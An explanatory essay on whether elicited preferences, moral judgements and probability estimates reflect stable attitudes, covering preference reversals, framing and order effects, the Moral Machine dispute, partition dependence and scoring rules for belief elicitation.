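When Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) tried to repeat the work, they found that arbitrary numbers had very weak effects on what people would pay or accept for ordinary goods and lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated the noise experiment and found a smaller difference than the original, which was not statistically significant. That doesn't prove there is no effect, and other researchers have found that arbitrary numbers have some influence on prices. But the keyboard figures are not a reliable guide to how far a random number typically moves a valuation. The evidence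 for preference reversals is much stronger, because sceptics repeatedly tried to remove them and failed.

### Can practice uncover a stable preference?

Charles Plott, who helped run the 1979 experiments, later offered a way to reconcile their results with economics. Under his discovered preference hypothesis (1996), people have stable preferences but need practice to find out what they are. Their first answers to an unfamiliar question are impulsive and easily swayed, but with repeated decisions, real consequences and feedback, their answers come to match those preferences. If he is right, most experiments on reversals stop before this can happen.

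Incentives alone do not seem to eliminate reversals. Slovic lists several attempts after Grether and Plott's. Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel raised the stakes, Reilly put the money on the desk in front of participants, and Knez and Smith let people trade the bets in an experimental market. Reversals became less common in some of these experiments but persisted in all of them. Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien carried out the kind of trades that Lichtenstein had talked the student through, taking money from people whose answers conflicted, and still observed reversals.

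Two later experiments did reduce the usual reversals. Chu and Chu (1990) also used trades that made people lose money when their answers were inconsistent, and people stopped giving such answers after a few rounds of losses. In Cox and Grether's *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1996), people stated their prices by bidding in auctions. In one type of auction, the usual reversals appeared in the first round, but by the fifth they were no more common than reversals in the opposite direction, and what remained looked like random error. Collins and James (2015) also attribute reversals to a combination of how people are asked to respond and randomness in their choices.

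These results are good evidence that the systematic part of the effect can disappear, but it is less clear that people are then revealing a preference they had all along. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 students about their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three more did so after hearing how they could lose money, and two insisted that their original answers reflected their true feelings. The nine who changed an answer may have discovered what they really wanted. Or, like the student who offered to cut his price to look rational, they may have learned only that inconsistency is embarrassing or expensive.

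If practice uncovers existing preferences, people's bids should move towards their own true values, whatever prices they see. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2003) found that bids in repeated auctions tended to move towards the previous market price, even though that price carried no information about how much bidders would enjoy the good. This suggests that a market can make people's answers more consistent partly by giving them a value to adopt.

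Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, take a position between the two views, concluding that people construct preferences when they are new to something and rely on stable ones once they have experience. They asked 84 students to consider annoying sounds that differed in loudness, length and the number of points earned for listening. Some students only read descriptions, some heard the sounds, and some chose between pairs. All of them then compared ten new sounds. Preferences settled fastest among students whose early choices had required real trade-offs, such as accepting a louder noise for more points. These results fit both Plott's prediction that practice brings stability and the idea that the students built their preferences during the experiment and then kept them.

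The market experiments are more reassuring about some settings than others. People who buy the same groceries every week, or trade the same securities all day, make many similar decisions and soon see the results. Other people may also profit from a trader's inconsistent prices. But experience helps only if people can see their inconsistencies. The Las Vegas players included professional dealers and had come to a casino to gamble, but they had little chance during the game to see that their choices and prices conflicted.

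Most formal elicitation is further from the conditions that made reversals disappear. Patients choose an operation once and never learn how the alternative would have gone. Poll respondents lose nothing by giving inconsistent answers. Annotators make many judgements, but they don't usually have to use the chatbot they helped to train. Surveys that put a price on the environment meet almost none of those conditions. In one that Slovic describes, 41% of people chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer.

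## Do wording, order and framing change moral and political judgements?

Choosing and pricing are different tasks, so people might reasonably approach them differently. Description invariance is a simpler test, because the task stays the same and only the wording changes. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group read about lives saved:

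- Under programme A, 200 people will be saved.
- Under programme B, there is a one-in-three chance that all 600 will be saved and a two-in-three chance that nobody will.

The other group read about deaths:

- Under programme C, 400 people will die.
- Under programme D, there is a one-in-three chance that nobody will die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 will.

McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) recount in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* that 72% of the first group chose A and only 22% of the second chose C, even though A and C have the same outcome, as do B and D.

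Prospect theory explains the switch by assuming that people judge outcomes as gains or losses, and that each extra life saved or lost matters a little less than the one before. Suppose the value of saving people, or the loss when they die, is the square root of their number. Saving 200 for certain is then worth 14.1, and a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth a third of 24.5, or 8.2, so people prefer the sure option. When the outcomes are described as deaths, 400 certain deaths count as a loss of 20, and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths counts as a loss of two-thirds of 24.5, or 16.3, so people prefer the gamble.

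The effect is real but smaller than it first appeared. In 2014 the Many Labs project, led by Richard Klein, repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found a difference between the two groups of about 0.6 standard deviations, roughly half the original. If people would otherwise divide evenly, an effect that size means a little over 60% take the sure option with one wording and a little under 40% with the other. Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, contrasts framing effects like this one with research on priming, the supposed influence of barely noticed cues. Much of that research has failed to replicate.

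Pollsters had found something similar decades earlier. In an experiment Donald Rugg published in 1941, 62% of Americans said the United States should not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 46% of a comparable group said it should forbid them. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in the 1970s. By then fewer people wanted to stop such speeches, but the gap between the two wordings was still large.

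"Forbid" sounds harsher than "not allow", so someone mildly opposed to the speeches may be unwilling to forbid or to allow them. Bregje Holleman, who studied such questions in the 1990s, concluded that both verbs measure the same attitude, but that the verb affects how people turn that attitude into a yes or a no. If so, these people have a view, but no single percentage describes how many want the speeches stopped. Comparing groups or years is safer, as long as the wording stays the same.

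### Which dilemma comes first

Professional philosophers should be harder to sway than poll respondents, at least on problems they teach. In the trolley problem, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In the version called Switch, you can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, you can stop it only by pushing someone into its path. Most people think pushing is wrong, and many think diverting it is acceptable.

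Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of such cases affected philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tried to eliminate the effect. They tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants rated each case from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 as neutral. Some saw Push, and others saw Drop, in which a lever opens a trapdoor under the victim.

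Across both groups, the average rating for Switch was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, so it seemed slightly good on its own but slightly bad after the more disturbing Push. The average for Push changed much less, from 5.5 to 5.2. When Switch came first, 24% of participants gave both the same rating, compared with 45% when Push came first.

Half of the participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering each question and were encouraged to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. They took about twice as long as the rest, but the order effect was no smaller among them. It was also no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems, or among those who said they already had a stable opinion. The comparisons between types of philosopher involved fewer people, so they could have missed a modest benefit of expertise.

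The same participants also answered problems like Tversky and Kahneman's. When the first of these problems described the outcomes as deaths, 79% of philosophers took the gamble, compared with 32% when it described them as lives saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%. Again, philosophers who said their opinions were stable were no less affected, so people's reports that their attitudes are settled are weak evidence that they are.

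Order may also affect whether people endorse general principles, though the evidence is less consistent. The doctrine of double effect holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a foreseen side effect, which would explain why pushing seems worse than switching. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, Schwitzgebel (2012) reports that 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine if they had seen Switch before Push, compared with 46% of those who had seen Push first. He suspects that many of them chose the principle to justify verdicts they had already reached on the cases. In the 2015 experiment, however, the figures were 59% and 62%, with no sign of the earlier effect.

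### How many people change their answer?

Most of these experiments show each version to a different group, so researchers can't observe any one person's answer changing. But the difference between the groups' answers gives a minimum for how many people would have answered differently if they had seen the other version.

| Question | One version | Other version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease problem: chose the sure option | 72% (saved) | 22% (die) | 50 points |
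| Philosophers: chose the gamble | 79% (die) | 32% (saved) | 47 points |
| Push and Switch: gave both the same rating | 45% (Push first) | 24% (Switch first) | 21 points |
| Speeches against democracy: would stop them | 62% (not allow) | 46% (forbid) | 16 points |

Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, used such gaps to estimate how reliable moral judgements are. She collected experiments on order and wording, including the 2012 results from philosophers, and treated the gap in each as the share of people whose judgement depended on the order or wording. In experiments with a significant effect, the gap averaged about 20 points, so she concluded that about 80% of people would have given the same judgement either way. She left out the disease problem because it asks people which programme they favour, not which is morally right.

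An average also hides differences between people who answered the same question. Suppose that in the disease problem the death wording only moves people towards the gamble. Then 22 people in 100 take the sure option with both wordings, 28 take the gamble with both, and 50 switch. Of the 72 who took the sure option when they read about lives saved, 50 (about 69%) would have gambled with the death wording, while none of the 28 who gambled would have switched. Demaree-Cotton points out that an answer that goes with the frame is much less secure than one that goes against it.

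The calculation assumes that nobody moves in the opposite direction. If 60% approve of an action under one description and 40% under another, 20% of people may switch. But the totals would be the same if everyone switched, 60% one way and 40% the other, although that is very unlikely. McDonald and colleagues similarly object that a difference between groups does not give the chance that wording determined a particular person's judgement. Demaree-Cotton herself acknowledges that the figures do not show whether a fifth of people are always swayed or everyone is swayed a fifth of the time.

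One remedy is to ask the same person both versions, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did for four kinds of moral framing in *Moral framing effects within subjects*. But this can exaggerate framing effects or hide them. Jenke and King found that 23% of people changed their answer when the question stayed the same, so some apparent framing effects would be ordinary inconsistency. People may also try to be consistent, which would hide real effects. In the 2015 experiment, each person answered a second problem with the opposite wording, and the answers were closer to those of people who had started with the other frame.

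McDonald and colleagues pooled 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that compared positive and negative descriptions of a moral problem. When different groups saw different versions, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations. Small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the literature, and suspiciously many published studies only just reached statistical significance. Correcting for the missing studies reduced the estimate to 0.22. On a question that would otherwise divide people evenly, an effect of that size would put the two groups about 10 percentage points apart, compared with about 20 before the correction.

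Even the corrected figure is better evidence about the disease problem than about moral judgement in general. Of the 243 effects that McDonald and colleagues compared, 116 came from the original problem, 91 from close variants, such as the same choice with a different catastrophe, and only 36 from anything else. The results also varied a lot between studies, so an average of 0.22 is compatible with the far larger effect among philosophers.

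Whether an 80% chance of giving the same answer is good enough depends on what the answer is for. Demaree-Cotton thinks 80% is probably enough, at least as a starting point for justified belief. McDonald and colleagues reply that even a smaller amount of unreliability may be too much when mistakes have serious consequences. Andow, in *Reliable but not home free?*, adds that framing may change how strongly people hold a view even when it does not change their verdict. That would matter for rating scales, which record strength as well as direction.

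### The Moral Machine and the missing option

The response options can matter as much as the wording. The Moral Machine website asked people what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail and somebody will die whatever it does. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Each scenario showed two outcomes, one if the car stayed on course and one if it swerved, and users clicked the one they preferred. The scenarios varied nine things, including the number of victims and their age, sex, fitness and social status.

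Because the scenarios varied several features at once, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected users' choices. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than old ones, averaged over everything else in the scenarios. Users also showed weaker preferences for sparing women, fit people and people of higher status, but they had no way to answer that a car should ignore such differences.

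In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) asked 2,352 people in Britain and the United States whom self-driving cars should be programmed to save, testing one difference between potential victims at a time, such as sex. Some people had to choose between saving men and saving women, and 87.7% of them chose women. Others could also choose to treat men and women equally, and 97.9% of them did.

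These results are compatible. Someone may think that a car should ignore sex, but still choose to save the woman if forced to pick. The forced question asks whom the car should favour if it must favour somebody. Only the other question asks whether it should favour anybody, so the first result does not show public support for cars that favour women.

*Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020), by the original team, accepted that the method of asking can affect the results but objected to the wording of the new option. The other two options mentioned killing one group to save another, while the new one mentioned only treating their lives equally. It could just as accurately have said that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection in a second study, where the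 equal option had the car decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 points on half of the questions, but 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore sex. A small majority, 53.1%, now preferred to spare people who obey the law over law-breakers.

The original team also had unpublished data from sliders. After 13 decisions, users could open a page that showed how much each feature seemed to matter to them, and move each slider towards one group or the other, or to the midpoint for equal treatment. The 585,531 users who moved at least one slider still clearly favoured humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally. The most common position for sex and fitness was equal treatment, consistent with the weak preferences in the original results. The sliders clearly conflicted with people's choices only on social status, where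 the choices had favoured high-status victims but the sliders mostly gave status no weight.

The slider responses are good evidence that forced choice did not create the strong preferences, but the test was not neutral. Each slider started at an estimate based on the user's earlier choices, which may have encouraged people to leave it nearby. Users also set the sliders just after 13 rounds of deciding who should die.

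The remaining disagreement is mainly about age. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally, while most Moral Machine users favoured the young even on the sliders. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods may be measuring "fragmented, inconsistent preferences". In a third study by Bigman and Gray, people chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car's decisions depended only on things like the number of lives at stake, while the other's also depended on age, sex and status. This was also a forced choice, but between rules, and 89.9% chose the car that ignored personal features.

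A "no preference" option lets people decline to judge. Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, showed 406 people eight crash scenarios in which the car could swerve, putting its passengers at risk, or carry on and hit pedestrians. Of 3,158 answers, 62.5% were for swerving, 18.6% for carrying on and 18.9% for no preference. Some people may have chosen "no preference" because they thought the outcomes equally bad, and others may have wanted to avoid an unpleasant decision, just as some survey respondents choose "don't know" when they do have an opinion. The result therefore does not show that nearly a fifth of answers are non-attitudes when people have to choose.

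Being able to choose "no preference" did not remove the main pattern. 81% of people wanted the car to swerve when there were more pedestrians than passengers and the car had a red light, compared with 46% when there were fewer pedestrians than passengers and the car had a green light. The share with no preference stayed between 15% and about 20% across the scenarios, and the researchers found no feature of the scenarios that explained it.

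Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019) tested whether people would decide differently if the crash felt real. In *How does the method change what we measure?*, they compared written descriptions with virtual reality, in which participants sat behind the wheel and had about four seconds to choose a lane. Across two studies with 178 participants, people saved children about 90% of the time and elderly people about 10% of the time, and the presentation made little difference to most choices. In the second study, people valued the elderly more in the realistic scenes, perhaps because the elderly characters looked younger on screen than the word "elderly" suggests. When participants had less than two seconds to respond, age affected their choices less, perhaps only because they made more mistakes.

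That agreement shows that forced choices are fairly reliable across presentations, but not whether they are a valid guide to policy, because every version of the experiment made people choose between two victims. The participants were also mostly young and recruited largely from one university.

Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019), in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, found an effect of time pressure in a simpler dilemma with one passenger and one pedestrian. People who had to answer within about five seconds sacrificed the pedestrian 21.5% of the time, compared with 36.5% for those who had up to 30 seconds. But the researchers excluded about a quarter of participants for answering too slowly in one condition or too quickly in the other, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

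### Are the two descriptions really equivalent?

A framing effect shows that people are inconsistent only if the two descriptions give them the same information. Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argued in 2006 that logically equivalent descriptions often do not, because a speaker's choice of words can reveal something about the situation. In one of their experiments, people poured half the water from a full glass into an empty one. They were more likely to choose the glass that had started full when asked for the "half-empty" glass than when asked for the "half-full" glass. A listener who hears "half-empty" can therefore reasonably guess that the glass used to be full.

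Sher and McKenzie call this information leakage. A patient who hears that an operation has a 90% survival rate may infer that the surgeon thinks well of it, or that 90% is better than usual. Those guesses would be sensible in conversation, but they are unfounded in an experiment, where the researcher picked the wording at random.

David Mandel raised a different objection to the disease problem in 2014. People often understand a number as a minimum, as when someone with three children truthfully says that she has two. If "200 people will be saved" means at least 200, the sure programme is better than the gamble, which saves 200 on average. If "400 people will die" means at least 400, the sure programme is worse than the gamble. It would then be rational to choose the sure programme in the first version and the gamble in the second. Mandel found that most people read the numbers as minimums,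 and that the framing effect disappeared when the problem specified exact numbers.

Other evidence suggests that this is not the whole explanation. In 2016 Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin taught participants how to interpret the missing information and quizzed them on it, but still found strong framing effects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman add that experts presumably know the numbers are meant to be exact, yet philosophers showed at least as large an effect as other academics. They also argue that if the wording changed what the options meant, it should have done so equally in both problems, but the effect was weaker in the second. This last argument is suggestive at best, because people who read the numbers as minimums might still have wanted their two answers to look consistent.

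The objection that the two wordings aren't equivalent is strongest for the forbid/allow gap. Forbidding something usually means passing a rule against it, while not allowing it can mean only withholding permission, so a person can support one and not the other without contradiction. Some of the effect in the disease problem would probably remain if everyone understood the numbers in the same way, though it is unclear how much.

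The objection about wording doesn't apply to order effects, because both groups read the same sentences. Order effects can still have a reasonable explanation, since reading Push first may remind people that killing one person to save five can be wrong, which Switch alone might not bring to mind. A philosopher who then judges Switch more harshly may be forming a view from relevant reasons. But the order of the cases doesn't affect whether diverting a boxcar is wrong, so her rating of Switch is a poor record of a settled attitude.

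Adding an equal-treatment option changes the question itself, so most of the Moral Machine dispute is not about framing. Support fell when the option mentioned killing, which is closer to a framing effect, though the two versions were not exact paraphrases. People still wanted to save more lives in all these formats, and order barely affected disapproval of pushing. Demaree-Cotton notes that framing effects outside ethics also tend to shrink or disappear when people hold strong attitudes, as many do about abortion.

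## Do probability questions record beliefs or create them?

We can check beliefs about facts against outcomes, but no later event can show that a philosopher rated Push too harshly. If a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of 100 days, it should rain on about 70 of them. Forecasters whose probabilities match how often the events happen are well calibrated.

But outcomes test the number a person gave, which may not be the number she believed. If it rains on 90 of those 100 days, the forecaster may have believed the chance was 70% each time and been wrong, or she may have believed it was 90% and said 70% because of something about the question or the payment. Researchers can separate belief from report by telling people the correct probability and seeing whether they repeat it, or by asking about the same belief in two formats.

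### When 50% means "no idea"

Most people answer survey questions about chances in multiples of five or ten. An answer of 40% from someone who uses only multiples of ten could mean anything from 35% to 45%, and an answer of 50% from someone who says only 0, 50 or 100 could mean anything from 25% to 75%. Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari suggested in 2010 that researchers look at each person's answers to many questions, infer how coarsely that person rounds, and treat each answer as a range. Rounding does the most harm with rare events, because risks of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 250 both round to 0%, though the second is four times as large.

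A different problem was that suspiciously many people answered 50% in surveys about unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, concluded that some of them were using "fifty-fifty" to mean they had no idea. The excess appeared when people had to supply a number themselves and disappeared when they had a scale with explicit options. In the terms used earlier, people who use 50% this way have a non-attitude, and their answer is a measurement artifact.

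The excess of 50% answers can badly distort an average. Suppose 80 people in 100 put their risk of a disease at 5%, and the other 20 have no idea and say 50%. The average is 14%, and a researcher might conclude that the public greatly exaggerates the risk.

Deleting every 50% answer would also remove the answers of people who really think the chances are even. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, looked instead at how to redistribute the excess 50% answers over the rest of the scale. A more direct method is to ask a follow-up question. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people for their chances of living or dying over the next ten years, then asked whether the number was a good estimate or they did not know the chances.

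### Unsure people answer nearer the middle

People who do have some idea of the answer also tend to stay too close to 50%. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, studied this with bags of coloured balls. A computer picked bag A or bag B, with known probabilities, and showed participants some balls drawn from it. Participants then stated the probability that it had picked bag A. Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives the correct answer. Participants also said how sure they were that the correct answer was within one percentage point of theirs.

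When the correct answer rose from 10% to 90%, the answers of participants who felt completely sure rose by about 57 points on average. Among those who felt only half sure, they rose by about 40. Enke and Graeber describe this with a simple mixture:

average answer = λ × correct answer + (1 - λ) × default

One model treats the average response to a probability question as a weighted average of the correct answer and a default, which is what someone would say without thinking about the problem. The default is estimated to be close to 50%. The weight on the correct answer, λ, falls as people become less sure. If λ is 0.7 and the default is 50%, a correct answer of 90% produces an average response of 78%, and a correct answer of 10% produces one of 22%.

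This can make the same person look optimistic about one thing and pessimistic about another. Enke and Graeber also asked 1,000 people how likely it was that $100 invested in large American companies would be worth less than a given amount a year later. Unsure people gave numbers that were too high for unlikely results and too low for likely ones, compared with how often those results had happened in the past. Someone who overstates the chance of a crash may not know what number to give.

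Part of the effect comes from how hard the question is. When Enke and Graeber replaced the percentages in the ball problem with arithmetic expressions, participants became less sure, and their answers moved closer to the middle.

It is less clear what people believe when they answer this way. They might start from 50% and adjust too little, and 78% may then be their honest conclusion. Or some might answer roughly at random or say "fifty-fifty". If three quarters of a group say 90% and the rest say 50%, the average is 80%, though nobody believes 80%. Enke and Graeber accept that their equation fits both accounts.

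### Listing more outcomes changes the probabilities

The probability that unsure people drift towards can depend on how many outcomes the question suggests, so it is not always 50%. In 2003, Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich asked some people for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the following week. They asked others for the probability that the hottest day would be Sunday. The questions mean the same thing, but the first suggests two outcomes (Sunday is hottest or it isn't) and the second suggests seven. Across several questions of this kind, 49% of people given the second type of wording answered exactly as if they had divided the probability equally among all the outcomes, compared with 19% of those given the first.

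This equal division is called the ignorance prior, and partition dependence is the tendency for answers to depend on how a question divides the outcomes. Fox and Robert Clemen, in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005), suggest that people start from the ignorance prior and adjust too little for what they know. Knowing more about the subject reduced the bias in their studies, but even experts in decision analysis showed it.

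A simplified formula shows how it works. Let b be the probability a person would give if the list of outcomes had no influence, n the number of outcomes listed, and w the weight she puts on dividing the probability equally:

p = w(1/n) + (1 - w)b

Suppose a respondent's knowledge supports a probability b of 0.3, and she gives a weight w of 0.4 to an even split across the listed outcomes. If the question lists two outcomes, she answers 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.38. If it lists six, she answers 0.4 × 0.167 + 0.6 × 0.3, or about 0.25, even though her knowledge is the same.

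*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* uses a linear model much like this one. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* adds two anchors from the person's answers to earlier questions. The version that Fox and Rottenstreich developed with Kelly See combines odds instead, where the odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen:

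p/(1 - p) = (1/(n - 1))^w × (b/(1 - b))^(1 - w)

For the example above, this gives 0.38 and 0.24, almost the same as before. The two versions differ more when people are nearly certain. If b is 0.01 and the question lists two outcomes, the simple formula gives 0.21 and the odds version gives 0.06. The odds version seems more realistic, since few people would put the chance of snow in July at one in five just because the question listed only two outcomes.

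Some reliance on equal division is sensible. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* models people as combining remembered or imagined cases with a prior that treats all the listed outcomes alike. In a simple version, the prior counts as one extra case for each listed outcome. If someone recalls ten similar cases, three of which had the outcome in question, her estimate is 4/12, or 33%, when two outcomes are listed and 4/16, or 25%, when six are. If she recalls 100 cases, including 30 with that outcome, the estimates are 30% and 29%. This fits the finding that knowledge reduces the bias. Letting whoever wrote the questionnaire set the number of outcomes is harder to justify, though respondents may reasonably take the list as a hint about which outcomes are worth considering.

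Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler had explained a related effect in 1994. In their support theory, people judge the probability of a description of an event, and not of the event itself. Each description has some amount of support, s, which depends on the evidence that comes to mind. When two descriptions cover all the possibilities, the judged probability of the first is:

P(A rather than B) = s(A)/(s(A) + s(B))

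Breaking a description into its parts usually brings more evidence to mind, which makes the event described seem more likely. Tversky and Koehler asked students how likely it was that a randomly chosen American's death had a natural cause, and the average answer was 58%. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes" separately, and their average answers of 22%, 18% and 33% add up to 73%.

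The true figure was above 90%, so unpacking made the answer more accurate. But unpacking unnatural causes into accidents, homicides and others raised their estimated total from 32% to 53%, which made it less accurate.

Leaving outcomes off a list can also have a large effect on the probabilities people give. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. With the full diagram, people gave "all other problems" a probability of about 8%. When the researchers removed three of the named categories, that figure should have risen to 47% to cover the missing reasons, but it rose only to 14%. Mechanics showed the same effect. One explanation is that people overlook reasons they are not shown, but Fox and Clemen found that this could not fully explain partition dependence, as the ignorance prior would predict.

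The effect of wording on stated probabilities has replicated fairly well. Ding and Feldman, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated four of Fox and Rottenstreich's studies with 603 Americans. In one, people read part of a recommendation letter and judged a candidate's chance of getting a job. The original median answer was 40% when the wording suggested two outcomes and 23% when it suggested one outcome for each candidate. The replication found the effect in this and most other scenarios, but Espinosa (2025) notes in *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing* that most of the effects were smaller than in the original.

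Ding and Feldman did not find consistent support for the original result on decisions, where 23% of people had taken a risky option with one wording and 11% with the other. The wording may change the number people state more reliably than it changes what they do. But researchers have found partition dependence in the choices of options traders, whose work depends on judging uncertain events. *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting* (2025) offers a model for inferring people's beliefs from their biased answers, but it assumes that they had a definite belief to recover.

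### Stating a range and judging a range

People can also express uncertainty by giving a range. If someone gives many 90% ranges, about 90% of them should contain the true value, but usually far fewer do. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people for ranges that should have contained the true value 98% of the time, but about 43% of the true values fell outside. In a 1999 paper by Joshua Klayman, Jack Soll and colleagues, 90% ranges contained the correct answer less than half the time.

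How overconfident people appear depends on the format of the question. Klayman and colleagues found little overconfidence when people chose between two answers and said how likely they were to be right. Anders Winman, Patrik Hansson and Peter Juslin (2004) came closer to asking the same question in two ways. Participants were very overconfident when they produced ranges for an unknown quantity, but the overconfidence almost disappeared when they judged the probability that given ranges contained it.

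Karl Halvor Teigen and Magne Jørgensen (2005) asked people how confident they were in the 90% ranges they had just given. Some groups said 50% or less, which was still higher than the share of their ranges that were right. They had not really believed that their ranges were 90% certain.

Juslin, Winman and Hansson later proposed the explanation that people accurately describe what they remember but treat a small sample as if it represented everything. Suppose someone has to guess the population of an unfamiliar country and can think of four similar countries. She gives the smallest and largest of their populations as her range. But the unfamiliar country is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to fifth in size among the five, and only the three middle positions fall inside her range. Her range will therefore contain the true population 60% of the time.

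Suppose someone instead gives her a range that contains 60% of all such countries and asks how likely it is to contain this one. If she answers with the share of her four remembered countries that fall inside it, she will sometimes say 25% and sometimes 100%, but her answers will average the correct 60%. She would therefore look overconfident in the first format and well calibrated in this one, even though she relies on the same four memories in both.

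Narrow ranges can do harm even when they come from sampling error of this kind. An engineer who relies on one will leave too little margin for error, whatever the person who gave it believed. Soll and Klayman (2004) asked for ranges in several ways and found that some were only 40% as wide as they needed to be, given how much people knew. People looked much more overconfident under some ways of asking than under others.

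### Paying people for honest probabilities

Economists often try to get people to report what they believe by paying them according to how close their answer was. A payment rule is a proper scoring rule if people earn the most on average by reporting their true belief. The best-known is the quadratic rule. For a top payment of $10, it pays:

$10 × (1 - (distance between report and outcome)²)

The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who believes that rain has an 80% chance would face these payments:

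| Report | Payment if it rains | Payment if it stays dry | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10.00 | $0.00 | $8.00 |
| 90% | $9.90 | $1.90 | $8.30 |
| 80% | $9.60 | $3.60 | $8.40 |
| 70% | $9.10 | $5.10 | $8.30 |
| 50% | $7.50 | $7.50 | $7.50 |

Under this rule, a person earns the most on average by reporting her true belief, whatever it is. If she believes p and reports q, she loses $10 × (q - p)² on average compared with reporting p. Because the gap is squared, the rule has a weakness in that small misreports are barely penalized. A report that is off by ten percentage points costs her only 10 cents on average.

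The rule also depends on people caring only about their average payment. A person who honestly reports 80% gets $9.60 if it rains and $3.60 if it doesn't. If she is risk-averse, an extra dollar matters more to her when she has only $3.60, so she will accept less if it rains to get more if it doesn't. If the value of money to her is its square root, her best report is about 74%, though she still believes 80%. A report of 50% pays $7.50 either way, so risk aversion pulls reports towards 50%.

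In *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, Hossain and Okui (2009) tried to solve this problem by paying people in chances to win a fixed prize. The experimenter compares the person's squared error with a random number between 0 and 1, and she wins if her squared error is smaller. If she reports 80%, she has a 96% chance of winning if it rains and a 36% chance if it doesn't, so the dollar payments in the table become percentages. Since she can only win the prize or not, her attitude to intermediate amounts of money no longer matters. In theory, anyone who wants the best overall chance of winning should report her true belief.

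Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people report a probability truthfully when accuracy gives them the best chance of a prize. They showed students a red urn and a blue urn and told them the probability of selecting the red one, such as 8 in 10. The students then reported that probability for a chance to win $8. The researchers told all of them that their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning. They also showed some students exactly how each possible answer would change their chances.

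These details made students more likely to answer wrongly. When the correct probability was not 50%, students who saw the details were wrong 52.8% of the time, compared with 20.3% for those who did not. Most of the extra errors were too close to 50%. The students already knew the correct probability, so those who answered wrongly were misreporting a belief, whereas Enke and Graeber's participants may have been unsure what to believe.

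The table suggests why. Moving from 80% to 70% lowers the chance of winning by 5 percentage points if the urn is red but raises it by 15 points if it is blue. If the chance of red is 80%, the overall chance of winning falls by just 1 point. One student noticed that answering 50% gave a 75% chance of winning with either urn, and mostly gave answers close to 50%. Risk-averse students were no more likely to misreport, so the rule may have prevented distortion from risk aversion, as it was designed to, but introduced a different distortion.

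Results from two more groups support this explanation. When Danz and colleagues added a calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning, the share of wrong answers fell to 39.8%. Another group started without the details but saw their chance of winning after each round. Over ten rounds, their share of wrong answers rose from 21.7% to 34.2% across all probabilities.

Telling participants the payment details can change a study's conclusions. In an earlier experiment, men were more confident than women of winning an arithmetic contest, which partly explained why more men chose to compete. Danz and colleagues repeated it using the binarized rule. When participants were not told the details, men rated their chance of coming first about 15 points higher than women who had performed equally well. When participants were told, the gap was 4 points and not statistically significant, apparently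 because men's more extreme answers had moved towards the middle. Enke and Graeber used the same payment rule for their ball problem, so it may have caused some of the compression there. It cannot explain the compression in the stock market forecasts, for which they did not pay.

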